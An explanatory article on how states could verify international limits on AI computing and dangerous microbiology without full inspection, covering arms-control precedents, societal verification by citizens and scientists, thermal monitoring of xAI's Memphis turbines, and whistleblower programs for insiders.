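# Societal verification and other ways to check AI computing and laboratory work without full inspection

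## What verification is and why states resist full inspection

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party to an agreement complies with it. The practice developed in arms control. Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check tamper-evident seals on nuclear material, and during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count each other's missile silos. Governments that agree, or consider agreeing, to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or dangerous microbiology will also want to know whether the others comply, but few will let foreign inspectors into every data center and laboratory. Verification will then depend heavily on methods that need little or no access, such as satellite images, customs records and societal verification. Societal verification relies on citizens, scientists, employees, journalists and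 private organizations as well as on governments and inspectors.

Verification means collecting evidence and using it to judge whether a state is complying with an agreement. The evidence might be an infrared image of a building that gives off far more heat than a warehouse should. Analysts would then judge whether the building is a data center, whether it exceeds an agreed size and whether its owner declared it. Governments may respond by asking for an explanation, demanding a visit, imposing sanctions or leaving the agreement. That response is enforcement, although the word "verification" is often used to cover it too. The response also determines how strong the evidence must be, since a faint signal can justify a question to the other government but be far too weak to justify sanctions.

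In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues give verification three purposes: to detect violations, to deter them, and to let a compliant state show openly that it is complying. Deterrence depends on speed as well as certainty. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of two parties who both gain from cooperating but are each tempted to cheat, cooperation lasts only if each side can notice cheating and respond before the cheater comes out ahead.

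Most verification starts from a declaration, which is a party's own report of its facilities, equipment or activities. A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. Suppose a company declares a data center with 20,000 AI chips that serves finished models to customers. The declaration is correct if the data center has 20,000 chips and they do that work, and complete only if the company has no second hall of chips elsewhere. If an institute declares one laboratory where staff grow anthrax bacteria for vaccine tests, an inspector can check that the declaration is correct by comparing it with the laboratory's freezers and notebooks, but it is complete only if no other room in the country holds work that should have been declared.

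Harack and colleagues attribute the difficulty to an uneven burden of proof. A state can show that it has something by presenting it, but showing that it lacks something takes a great deal of evidence of many kinds. Verifiers can partly address this by looking for contradictions between a declaration and other records. Where an activity needs a scarce input, they can also subtract the amount they have accounted for from the total. If a state owns a million AI chips and inspectors can account for 950,000, a hidden project has at most 50,000 to work with. This calculation depends on an accurate total, which inspectors would not have if the state were making chips in secret.

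### What there is to check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two violations of a possible AI agreement. One is an unauthorized data center, which breaks a rule on the size, number or location of large computing sites. The other is an unauthorized training run, the computation that produces or substantially changes an AI model. An unauthorized training run can take place inside a legal data center, so it may go undetected even if satellite images reveal every data center.

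Compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, is the natural thing to limit. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic, and an agreement might forbid training runs above a set number. Wasil and colleagues put the largest runs of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, the compute used in frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade. At that pace, the largest runs of late 2026 would use more than ten times as much compute as those of 2024.

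An Nvidia H100, a chip often used as the unit for comparing clusters, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a month, and one thousand would take nine or ten months. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so ten thousand need up to 7 megawatts and a hundred thousand up to 70, not counting the servers around them and the cooling. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. Large clusters therefore need heavy electrical connections and rows of cooling equipment, but a cluster of one thousand chips needs no more power than a big office building.

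The UN board gives several reasons for checking compute rather than the data or algorithms that also go into a model. Chips are physical objects that can be counted and can't be copied like files. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Two developments could make checking compute less effective, and Harack and colleagues plan for both. Developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so that no single site stands out. Better algorithms may also draw more capability from the same compute, so that the models allowed under a fixed threshold become stronger every year.

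Microbiology has no measure comparable to the FLOP. Much of the work relevant to an agreement is dual-use, meaning that it serves both medicine and weapons. Testing a vaccine against a pathogen, for example, requires growing the pathogen. Inspectors can check containment, the barriers between the organisms and people, which laboratories grade in four biosafety levels. At level 4, staff wear air-supplied suits or work through sealed cabinets, and the building filters its exhaust air and sterilizes its waste. These features are expensive and hard to hide completely, but they exist to protect workers and neighbors, and a covert program that accepts the danger can do without them. Such a program also needs little space. A capable laboratory fits into a few ordinary rooms, with incubators, centrifuges and fermenters of the kind that universities and drug companies routinely buy. The subtraction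 that works for chips also fails here because microbes multiply, so one vial missing from an inventory can become a large stock within days or weeks.

### A ladder of access

The methods for checking AI computing or laboratory work range from those a state cannot prevent to those that put foreign staff permanently inside its buildings.

| Rung | What the watched state must accept | AI computing | Laboratory work |
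|---|---|---|---|
| Remote observation | Nothing | Images of buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | Images of construction, ventilation and guarding |
| Outside informants | Nothing, though it can punish them | Employees, contractors, local residents | Scientists, technicians, suppliers, physicians |
| Declarations | A report of its own making | Lists of data centers, chips and large training runs | Lists of high-containment laboratories, biodefense programs and outbreaks |
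| Meters on site | Installation and upkeep of instruments | Power and network meters | No close equivalent |
| Challenge inspections | Entry at short notice on suspicion | Chip counts and activity logs at a suspect site | Samples, records and interviews at a suspect laboratory |
| Permanent inspectors | Constant presence | Staff who watch the hardware and any changes to it | Staff who watch the work and the stocks |

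The more intrusive methods have precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections, and the START I treaty between Washington and Moscow allowed continuous monitoring at certain missile plants. Its successor, New START, allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, each limited to a narrow list of things to count. Meters are a newer treaty tool. The UN board describes power meters and network monitors that detect tampering and send their readings to a distant verifier, but cannot show what the computation is about. More intrusive methods do not always reveal more, since one engineer who worked on a secret project may know more about it than an inspection team that spends two days in the wrong building.

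Wasil and colleagues instead group ten verification methods by whose cooperation they need. Five need none from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They call all five national technical means, though in arms control that term usually covers only a state's own remote monitoring, such as satellites and signals collection. Three methods need access for inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The other two need special hardware: chips that report their location and chips that signal forbidden uses. Nvidia has built hardware of the second kind for commercial reasons, in graphics cards whose firmware and drivers detected when they were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

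Wasil and colleagues also name a way to evade each method. A state could put a data center underground and pump the heat into a lake, or build it inside a power plant, where a heavy electrical load would attract no notice. It could buy through shell companies, keep the project team small, or falsify the logs that inspectors read. They hope that one method will catch what another misses. That is plausible, but the support comes from precedent in other fields, such as nuclear safeguards and bank reporting, and they give no detection rates for any method. Special hardware is also limited because millions of advanced chips without it are already in circulation.

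### Why states stop short of the top rung

Permanent inspectors at every site would settle most doubts about compliance and cost little compared with an arms race. States may refuse them because they plan to cheat, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that honest states also have reason to refuse.

Coe and Vaynman begin with two states, one of which could arm itself while the other watches. Both would save money if the first agreed not to arm. For the deal to hold, the watcher must catch cheating often enough to deter it, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If spies and satellites can do this, the deal needs no inspections. Otherwise, the watched state has to open up. But an inspector who can see forbidden weapons can also see other things, such as where the air defenses are or how few shells the depots hold. Past a certain level of openness,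 the watcher gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The watched state foresees this and stays closed. The security requirement is that openness remain below that level. A deal with inspections is possible only if some level of openness satisfies both requirements.

The transparency requirement has an exact form. Let τ be the chance that the watcher detects an attempt to arm in a given period, λ the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and k its cost. Let G be what success is worth to the cheat, over and above what it would have after detection and punishment. S is the surplus that the deal creates compared with its collapse, and δ, a number just below 1, is the weight both sides give to the next period. A deal can deter cheating if

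δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the most that the watcher can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheating state loses it, either because the new weapons become known or because the watcher notices the attempt earlier. With the invented values δ = 0.99, λ = 0.1, k = 0.5, G = 20 and S = 5, the watcher needs a 22 percent chance per period of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If λ doubles to 0.2, so that cheating works faster, the required chance rises to 62 percent. Monitoring therefore need not be perfect, but the watcher needs a much higher chance per period of detecting a quick violation than a slow one. The model leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman note that a high rate of them would make any deal harder to sustain, since an honest state might be punished anyway.

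A state's refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of guilt than it looks, as the case of Iraq shows. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of a security service that both concealed weapons work and guarded his life. At the time, the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States went to war in 2003.

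Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build in shipyards that anyone could watch. They failed to limit aircraft. Civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so a deal would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want them to discover how low its stocks of war material were. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles addressed a similar problem by limiting inspections. The United States first proposed inspections at any place and any time, then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal. Negotiators agreed to much narrower measures, including a sensor at one production site that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

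These cases come from arms races that account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which makes them important but not necessarily representative. Domestic upheaval, such as a change of leaders, also helps explain when rivals agree and how intrusive their verification is, according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). Still, the trade-off explains why states with nothing forbidden to hide also turn inspectors away, which bad faith alone does not.

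The security risk of an inspection depends on what is being controlled and what else is nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, which is done slowly in a few large plants, with a ban on making that material into weapons, which is quick, small-scale work that looks like ordinary explosives testing. A large data center resembles the plants, while a laboratory is closer to the weapons work.

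How much an AI inspection reveals depends on whether the rule limits the amount of computing or the contents of a model. To check a cap on training compute, an inspector needs chip counts, hours of operation and perhaps power readings. These reveal something about a country's capacity, and a military that depends on its chips will not want a rival to know where they all are, but they do not give away a model. To check a ban on models with some dangerous capability, somebody has to test the model and may have to examine its code and training data. The core of a model is its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies the file containing them has the model. Inspecting a missile does not create this risk of copying. An AI inspection open enough to reassure a rival could therefore also give it the advantage that the agreement was meant to limit.

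Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, proposes using computer code to carry out inspections. Under confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips, both sides read the test program in advance, and the hardware runs it on the private model and releases only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated this kind of exchange. Harack thinks the technique is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. A more secure version would add cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that identify a set of data without disclosing it, and would run the tests in a neutral data center under joint guard. Experts disagree about how soon rival states could trust hardware-based checks. The UN board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of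 millions of dollars to impossible.

In biology, the evidence an inspector needs may also be what a laboratory wants to keep secret. To find out whether a fermenter held a vaccine strain or a weapon, an inspector would sequence a sample and read the batch records. These would reveal the genome of the production strain and the conditions under which it grows, which a competitor would want to know. Inspecting biodefense laboratories could also expose a country's weaknesses, the same problem Britain had with its half-empty depots. Records that show which pathogens a country's vaccines and detectors can handle also show which ones they cannot, and an attacker could choose a pathogen accordingly.

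Harack and colleagues count the exposure of trade secrets among the main reasons why the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, has no verification system. They also say that the great powers doubted covert violations would seriously threaten them, partly because they had nuclear weapons, so G in the inequality above looked small. Less revealing methods of inspection would help if secrecy is the obstacle, but if the obstacle is indifference, they would change little until governments came to think a hidden biological program more dangerous than they did in 1972.

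Coe and Vaynman name three things that ease the trade-off. A third party can inspect and report only whether a state complies, though this can go wrong, as when the United States infiltrated the UN teams in Iraq. Better sensors let observers see more from outside. An open society has less to lose from inspection and is easier to monitor without it, because its press and citizens already reveal so much.

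### Agreements at the end of 2026

As of December 2026 no treaty limits the development of AI, and the BWC still has no means of verification, since an attempt to add a protocol for it failed in 2001. Governments have signed voluntary AI declarations, beginning with the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, but these give nobody the right to check anything. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. The White House did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, ruled out any move toward global governance. By mid-November public statements still did not say who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China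 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Even then the channel would carry only what each government chose to send. Later in November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from their talks includes this understanding, so there is no text to measure compliance against.

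## Societal verification: citizens, scientists and organizations as monitors

The idea of asking ordinary citizens to help check arms agreements dates from the start of the nuclear age. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, described it in a 1946 essay, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023). Seymour Melman, a professor at Columbia University, gave it a practical form after studying how a country might secretly build long-range missiles under a disarmament treaty. In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958) found that physical inspection had serious gaps. Aerial photographs could not reveal missiles already in well-concealed positions. Engineers could build many guidance systems from ordinary radio parts, and nobody had a reliable way to check a government's figures for past production. In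 one earlier case, arms makers had put a small workshop inside a leather tannery, and the smell kept inspectors out.

Melman therefore proposed to rely on the people a secret project needs. An intercontinental missile cost about $2 million, which at $5 an hour came to 400,000 hours of work. The 200 to 400 missiles that Melman thought sufficient to devastate a large country would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years. A government might hide the factories, but any one of the thousands of people working in them could reveal the project. Melman called the method "inspection by the people". A treaty would make it every citizen's duty to report violations to an international inspectorate, which would publish a list of suspicious signs and a postal address. To detect interference with the mail, the inspectorate would send itself test letters from all over the country and check whether any went missing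 or arrived opened. It would also protect informants and help them move abroad.

To find out whether people would report a violation in their own country, Melman's colleague William Evan, a sociologist, had polling organizations in six countries ask three questions in March 1958. The first was whether people favored a worldwide organization that would make sure, by regular inspection, that no nation made nuclear bombs or missiles. The second was whether they favored making it each person's duty to report secret attempts. The third was whether they would themselves report someone in their country who was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons.

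| Country | People polled | Favor inspection | Favor a duty to report | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,602 | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% |

Melman thought that even half this support would be a powerful check on secret rearmament. Scientists and engineers, who are the most likely to understand what they see, were more willing to report than everyone else, by 84 percent to 69, although the six samples included only 51 of them. The figures are less reliable than they look. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, noticed that the third question asks about "someone" in the country, and many respondents may have pictured a private plotter rather than their own government. The Indian sample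 contained 189 men and only 61 women, and the women were much less willing to report, so the Indian figure is probably too high. More Americans said they would report a violation than wanted the inspections, and many explained that if the law required reporting, a citizen should obey it.

Nobody polled people in the Soviet Union or its allied countries. Melman doubted that the answers would have meant much there, because such a poll depends on people being able to criticize their government without fear. Unless they gained that freedom, he expected inspectors there to get almost no help from the public.

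### From a legal duty to a failed clause

Other writers of the period proposed legal protections for people who report violations. *Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993) quotes rules that Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted for a United Nations inspection service. Anyone with information about a violation would have to report it immediately. The General Assembly would provide rewards and arrange asylum for informants and their families, and no nation could penalize them. Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of $1 million, which the accused government would pay and get back if the information proved wrong.

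Lewis Bohn, who had written on the subject at the RAND Corporation in 1956, went further in a 1961 essay on non-physical inspection. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes the general approach as looking for violations in people rather than in places. Bohn wanted every member state to make it a crime to violate the agreement or to keep a violation secret from the international agency. Each government would also have to publicize these laws at home, and failure to do so would count as a major violation. The publicity requirement is easier to check than the ban on weapons, because a foreigner with no hope of finding a hidden weapon can still tell from the newspapers whether a government is advertising the duty to report.

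In 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would accept a plan of this kind, and Khrushchev said he was ready to sign it at any time. Nothing came of it. Al-Sayed and colleagues recount that American officials worried about spying, and that reconnaissance satellites soon let governments watch large weapons sites without citizens' help.

Joseph Rotblat, another physicist from the atomic bomb project, revived the idea in 1992 and called it societal verification. He thought that technical methods that were 90 to 95 percent effective were good enough for most weapons but not for a ban on all nuclear weapons, because a state that kept even a few could blackmail the others. Citizens' reports would help detect what those methods missed. He expected such reports to work better for nuclear weapons than for other kinds, because a bomb project needs many specialists and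 complex facilities, and because people fear nuclear war enough to act. The point about specialists and facilities applies fairly well to the largest AI projects but poorly to small microbiology laboratories.

Supporters later proposed a "Rotblat clause" for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It would have written societal verification, and protection for those who take part, into the treaty. The negotiating governments did not agree to it, even though none of them had nuclear weapons of their own to hide.

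### Inside and outside

Al-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two models in Rotblat's work. In one, people inside the relevant facilities, industries and disciplines blow the whistle on signs such as unusual recruitment, purchases or research. In the other, people outside the program watch its effects on the surrounding land and communities, such as construction, transport and pollution. Insiders know more, but they take a greater risk by speaking up and may not always report what they know. Outsiders don't need permission to watch, but they are limited to what they can see, hear or measure from outside the facility.

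Most journalists look for news and may drop a site when readers lose interest, whereas monitors of either kind have to keep checking whether its owner is complying with an agreed limit. Intelligence services also check limits, and may buy the same satellite images, but they work for one government and usually keep their evidence secret, so other governments have to take their word for it. In the early 2000s, the United States and Britain made unfounded allegations about Iraq, which Al-Sayed and colleagues count among the reasons why independent analysts took up this work.

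Societal verification is hard to separate from informing on neighbors. An informer typically reports a private person to a government that has power over both of them, while a citizen monitor is supposed to report a powerful project to a body the project does not control. But Portnoy describes the original plan as having people report on both their governments and their neighbors. Rotblat wanted organizations of scientists to keep a register of their colleagues and to note who changed jobs or stopped publishing. He admitted that reporting carries the stigma of spying on one's fellows and hoped that a law would remove it, but a law might do that without removing the harm to privacy. A register of facilities and large purchases would intrude less, though it would miss a microbiologist who suddenly stops publishing.

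### What the internet added

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), a working group of government officials and outside experts dropped citizens' duty to report. The group redefined societal verification as states or international organizations using information that individuals and expert communities produce. It did not want to turn citizens into whistleblowers or amateur spies. Governments could observe what people already post and publish, or mobilize them to collect new information, but governments would still judge whether a state had complied. Al-Sayed and colleagues see nearly the opposite purpose in societal verification. They write that, for an advocate of Rotblat's vision, citizens should hold their own governments to account, and that without this aim the practice may spread distrust.

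The working group was most positive about satellite images. The first publicly available ones, in 1972, had a resolution of 80 meters, too coarse for verification. By 2014 anyone could buy images with a resolution of 50 centimeters. But images need interpretation, and as more people used them, poorly trained analysts made more mistakes. The group concluded that images would always need corroboration from other sources.

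There was less evidence that social media could help. In 2012 Facebook users publicized the theft of radioactive sources from a nuclear plant under construction in Egypt, well before the official media did. On Twitter a tiny number of users dominated the flow of information, and the group found little evidence that it was useful for gathering specific intelligence, though it could help to gauge public opinion. Crowdsourcing, in which many people each contribute a small piece of information, had worked best in disasters. Relief workers used Ushahidi, a mapping platform, to collect reports sent by telephone, and after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan dozens of websites mapped radiation. These cases are encouraging, but they were easy because nobody was trying to hide the disasters.

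The group expected public data to be at least a useful addition to existing methods, above all for finding undeclared sites, but left open whether it would transform those methods. It thought the main obstacles were organizational. For example, governments had not worked out what to do when outside experts publicly reached one conclusion and officials with secret evidence reached another. The group was fairly permissive about privacy, holding that sensitive information needs protection but that some risk of exposing it might be worth accepting.

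### Counting turbines in Memphis

A dispute over air pollution in Memphis, Tennessee, produced a good example of outside monitoring at an AI site. In June 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI began operating a data center there called Colossus, and it brought in gas turbines to power the computers. In January 2025 it applied for air permits for 15 turbines, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025). The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, then obtained photographs from a flight by the organization SouthWings and counted 35. Their combined capacity was 422 megawatts, about that of a utility's gas power plant in a nearby town, as the group reported in *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number ...*

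The mayor, Paul Young, answered that he had been in contact with xAI and that the company was not using all the turbines, CleanTechnica (2025) reported. He said 15 were in use, according to Willison (2025), a technology blogger who cites *The Guardian*. A parked turbine looks much like a running one in ordinary aerial photographs, so the group and SouthWings flew over again in April with a thermal camera. They found 33 of the 35 turbines giving off significant heat, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Resistance to Elon Musk's xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger*.

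The group was campaigning against the turbines, so it had an interest in a high count. But others could check what it had recorded, and by June another organization, Oil Field Witness, had filmed the plumes. That month the Southern Environmental Law Center gave notice of a lawsuit on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organization. xAI then removed the unpermitted turbines, and in July the county approved a permit for 15, according to the group's timeline, *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The images did not establish whether xAI had broken the law. One defense, which Willison quotes from a webinar, was that temporary turbines may stand for up to 364 days without a permit.

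An analyst could get only a very rough upper limit on computing from these images. If the turbines were all the same size and each H100, with its share of servers and cooling, needed 1.4 kilowatts, fifteen turbines at full power could supply about 130,000 chips and 33 could supply about 285,000. The difference of 155,000 chips is more than fifteen times the size of the cluster that could reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a month. The true figures could be far from these, because a hot turbine may be running at a fraction of its capacity or standing by as a backup, and a data center may also draw power from the grid. An analyst also couldn't tell from the heat what kind of chips were inside, or whether they were training a new model or answering questions from users of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

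Colossus was also publicly known. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* notes that the company had advertised it as the world's largest AI supercomputer. The flights therefore checked a statement about a known site and did not test whether anyone could find an unknown one.

At xAI's second Memphis project, documents revealed more than cameras did. Floodlight's journalists flew a thermal drone over the turbines, which are mostly across the state line in Mississippi. The full count came in July 2026 from emails between regulators and the company's consultants, which reporters got through a public records request. According to Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*, xAI had installed 59 unpermitted turbines, about double the 27 it had acknowledged. Two of them were at a site the reporters could not locate, so a drone would not have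 found them. Records requests work only in countries that give citizens access to regulators' correspondence.

### What outside monitoring depends on

Portnoy listed four conditions for reporting by the public: enough people must be willing to report, they must have a secure channel, they must recognize a violation, and somebody must be able to check what they report. Outside monitoring also requires that the activity leave traces in public view, that someone look at them, and that the people who receive any resulting report believe it.

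All five steps have to succeed. If each has an 80 percent chance of success, a figure invented for illustration, the whole chain works only about one time in three. Extra watchers can improve the odds that somebody looks, understands and gets a message out, but they cannot create a trace where there is none or make a distrusted source believable. If the odds of a trace existing and of the source being believed each stay at 80 percent, even an unlimited number of watchers would catch no more than 64 percent of violations.

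A site like Colossus leaves many traces, a cluster of one thousand chips leaves few, and a small microbiology laboratory may leave none until something goes wrong. Melman included certain accidents among the signs that citizens should report. An outbreak near a laboratory would be one, but by then the forbidden work would be well under way. He also saw that a state might turn to biological weapons to get around inspectors who were watching its nuclear and missile plants.

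Someone must also have a reason to look. People in Memphis looked because they feared smog and asthma, and they happened to produce information about an AI data center. A data center in a desert or on a military base has no such neighbors. Satellites can observe it instead, but somebody has to choose where to point them. Al-Sayed and colleagues describe a "selective gaze," in which most of the groups that do this work are in the United States and Western Europe and tend to study countries that their own governments already distrust. Under an agreement between the United States and China, American sites would face residents, lawsuits and records requests, while Chinese sites would face mainly foreign analysts with satellite images. A laboratory's neighbors seldom know what goes on inside it, so other scientists are better placed to monitor it, since they can at least follow what it publishes.

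Recognizing a violation was easy in Memphis because the claim was a number that anyone could check by counting hot turbines. Outsiders have nothing similar to count when the limit is on the size of training runs, so drafters who want help from the public would do better to limit something visible as well, such as a site's power capacity. Melman and Portnoy both wanted the inspectorate to publish lists of suspicious signs. A list for AI could be fairly specific: a large substation and rows of cooling equipment at an undeclared address. A list for microbiology would include fermenters, centrifuges and shipments of growth medium, which drug companies also use, so it would lead to many reports about them.

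In Tennessee the reporting channel was a press release, but under a harsher government, providing a channel is the hardest part of the scheme. Earlier proposals included walk-in offices that grant asylum and even a radio transmitter in every household. Portnoy thought these too intrusive for governments to accept and preferred Melman's mail system with its test letters. Rotblat considered Saddam Hussein's Iraq as a hard case. He argued that if Iraq refused to join the treaty, other states would assume the worst and impose sanctions. If it joined, it would have to admit monitoring offices, where citizens could report violations. This assumes, without showing, that a dictator who signs a treaty will let people enter those offices unharmed. Portnoy replied that suppressing informants would itself be evidence of a violation, but he conceded that no treaty could protect them from informal reprisals.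 Analysts abroad who study satellite images run no such risk, which partly solves the problem for large data centers. It helps little with laboratories, because analysts can learn so little from the outside of the building.

Even a report that gets through may be false. Rotblat foresaw that a government planning to cheat might flood the system with hoaxes to discredit it. He proposed to disregard anonymous reports, investigate the people who made the others and perhaps punish deliberate lies. These rules would also silence honest informants who dare not give their names, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's group acknowledged that reports cannot always be both validated and anonymous. Portnoy looked at how the European Commission of Human Rights handled a large number of complaints. It had received more than 4,600 applications since 1953 and rejected about 95 percent of them without asking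 the accused government to comment. Only about 18 cases went on to a higher body. For arms control, Portnoy suggested that a rival power should check each report against its own satellite images and intelligence before anyone confronted the accused. That would remove many false alarms, but a government with its own reasons to believe or ignore a report would be the first to judge it.

Generative AI has made it much easier to plant false evidence. A forger can now produce a plausible thermal image or laboratory memo in minutes, and a government exposed by a genuine image can call it a fake. Claims about buildings are easier to recheck than claims based on documents, because a second group can fly over the same site or order its own satellite image, while rechecking a leaked memo about an experiment requires access to the laboratory. Analysts who use machine learning to sort large volumes of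 public data also face what Al-Sayed and colleagues call data poisoning, in which an adversary plants false material in the data so that the system draws the wrong conclusions.

Publishing a claim before anyone has checked it can also do harm. If a website wrongly accuses an institute of making weapons, the institute's staff may face threats over what was in fact vaccine research. An inspectorate that received reports in confidence and investigated first would protect them from this, but it would lose some of the public pressure that campaigners applied in Memphis.

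## Reports from insiders: whistleblowers, defectors and interviews

Neighbors can count a data center's turbines, but only people who work inside know what its chips are computing. These insiders can reveal a violation in three ways. A whistleblower reports it deliberately. An interviewee may reveal it by accident, for example by describing a job that does not match the employer's declaration. Others pass information to a foreign intelligence service, either as recruited agents or by defecting, as some scientists from the Soviet biological weapons program did.

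*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts these three methods among six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI computing. The other three depend on features inside the chips or on devices attached to them, and much of that technology does not exist yet, whereas governments could start talking to people almost immediately. The first three all rely on Melman's point that everyone in a secret project has to keep quiet.

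Whistleblower programs and interviews work best when the watched state cooperates, because it has to let its staff meet foreign officials, but intelligence services don't need its permission. Baker and colleagues would leave spying to national services, because these have decades of experience and because an international agency with the authority to spy would expose states to new risks. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national services rather than through its own work. A country with a weak service could rely on rivals such as the United States and China, which have strong reasons to look for each other's violations, but it would have to trust what they reported.

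The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. For an AI agreement, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests asking researchers what they have worked on since the restrictions took effect. People who want to hide something have to agree on a story and tell it consistently, which gets harder as the group grows. Scher would let a researcher's home government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but few researchers will contradict the official story with a government representative present. Better lie detectors would make interviews more informative, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. Scher lists polygraphs as a possible extra check, though scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

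### A whistleblower program, step by step

Baker and colleagues describe a program that both sides would agree on in advance. The first step is to identify who would know about a violation. If a company lied about a training run, those people would include the researchers and engineers who worked on it, the officials who ordered the lie, and any specialists who made the monitoring equipment give false readings. A hidden data center would involve many more people, including builders, guards, maintenance workers, suppliers of chips and power, and purchasing, finance and legal staff.

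These employees then make regular visits to a building that the verifier controls, perhaps an office near their own. The program uses visits rather than encrypted messages, which would be simpler, because encryption does not help people whose computers the state has tampered with or whose screens a camera can see. Employees go whether or not they have anything to report, and every visit lasts equally long, so neither attendance nor the length of a visit reveals who reported something. Sending everyone would be impractical at a company like TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees, so the program would concentrate on the most relevant staff.

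A cheating state could leave people who know about the violation off its staff list, or send impostors to the interviews. To detect this, the verifier would compare the list with publications and social media, test whether interviewees know what their jobs require, and check whether the number of staff is normal for the work. The impostors could also report the deception.

During the visit, employees read the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their own work and say whether those parts are true. Suppose an engineer spent March training a model on 8,000 chips, but the declaration lists those chips as answering customers' questions all month. The engineer can point out the mismatch without knowing what the agreement forbids or what the rest of the company does. In one low-tech version, the employee reads the declaration on an ordinary computer in a room with a representative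 of each side. Neither representative can see the screen, so the verifier doesn't learn the company's secrets and the company doesn't learn what the employee looked at. To check that the company hasn't prepared a special, truthful copy for the room, the verifier compares the file's hash, a short string that changes if the file does, with the hash of what the company declared elsewhere.

Both sides also agree on what the verifier may ask and how much an employee may disclose. An employee could describe a violation in general terms and say where to look, but could not hand over a model, its data or its code. If the verifier pressed for more, the employee could tell the company. Without such limits, a state would have the same reason to refuse the program as it has to refuse inspectors.

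No state has tried a program like this for AI, and Baker and colleagues are unsure it would work against a state that divided up the knowledge and chose loyal staff. Equal visits also conceal an informant's identity only until somebody acts on the report. If inspectors go straight to a particular hall a week later, the security service can ask who knew about that hall.

Laboratory staff could check a declaration in much the same way, by comparing the declared organisms and quantities with what they handle. Their answers would be less conclusive, because a technician may truthfully confirm that a laboratory grows anthrax bacteria for vaccine tests without knowing that some of the culture goes elsewhere.

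### Protection, asylum and money

Whistleblowers also need protection after they have spoken. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would protect employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers who report violations in good faith, along with their family members and close associates. Governments would have to prevent retaliation, including dismissal, visa cancellation and imprisonment. Non-disclosure agreements would not apply to these reports. Whistleblowers could remain anonymous, and other member states would offer them and their families asylum and safe passage. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the treaty, so other governments could respond with sanctions even if they never proved the original report.

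Scher and colleagues added these rules because the IAEA's safeguards lack them and do not protect nuclear informants from retaliation by their own governments. Asylum for people with sensitive knowledge has precedents, including a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists and other specialists.

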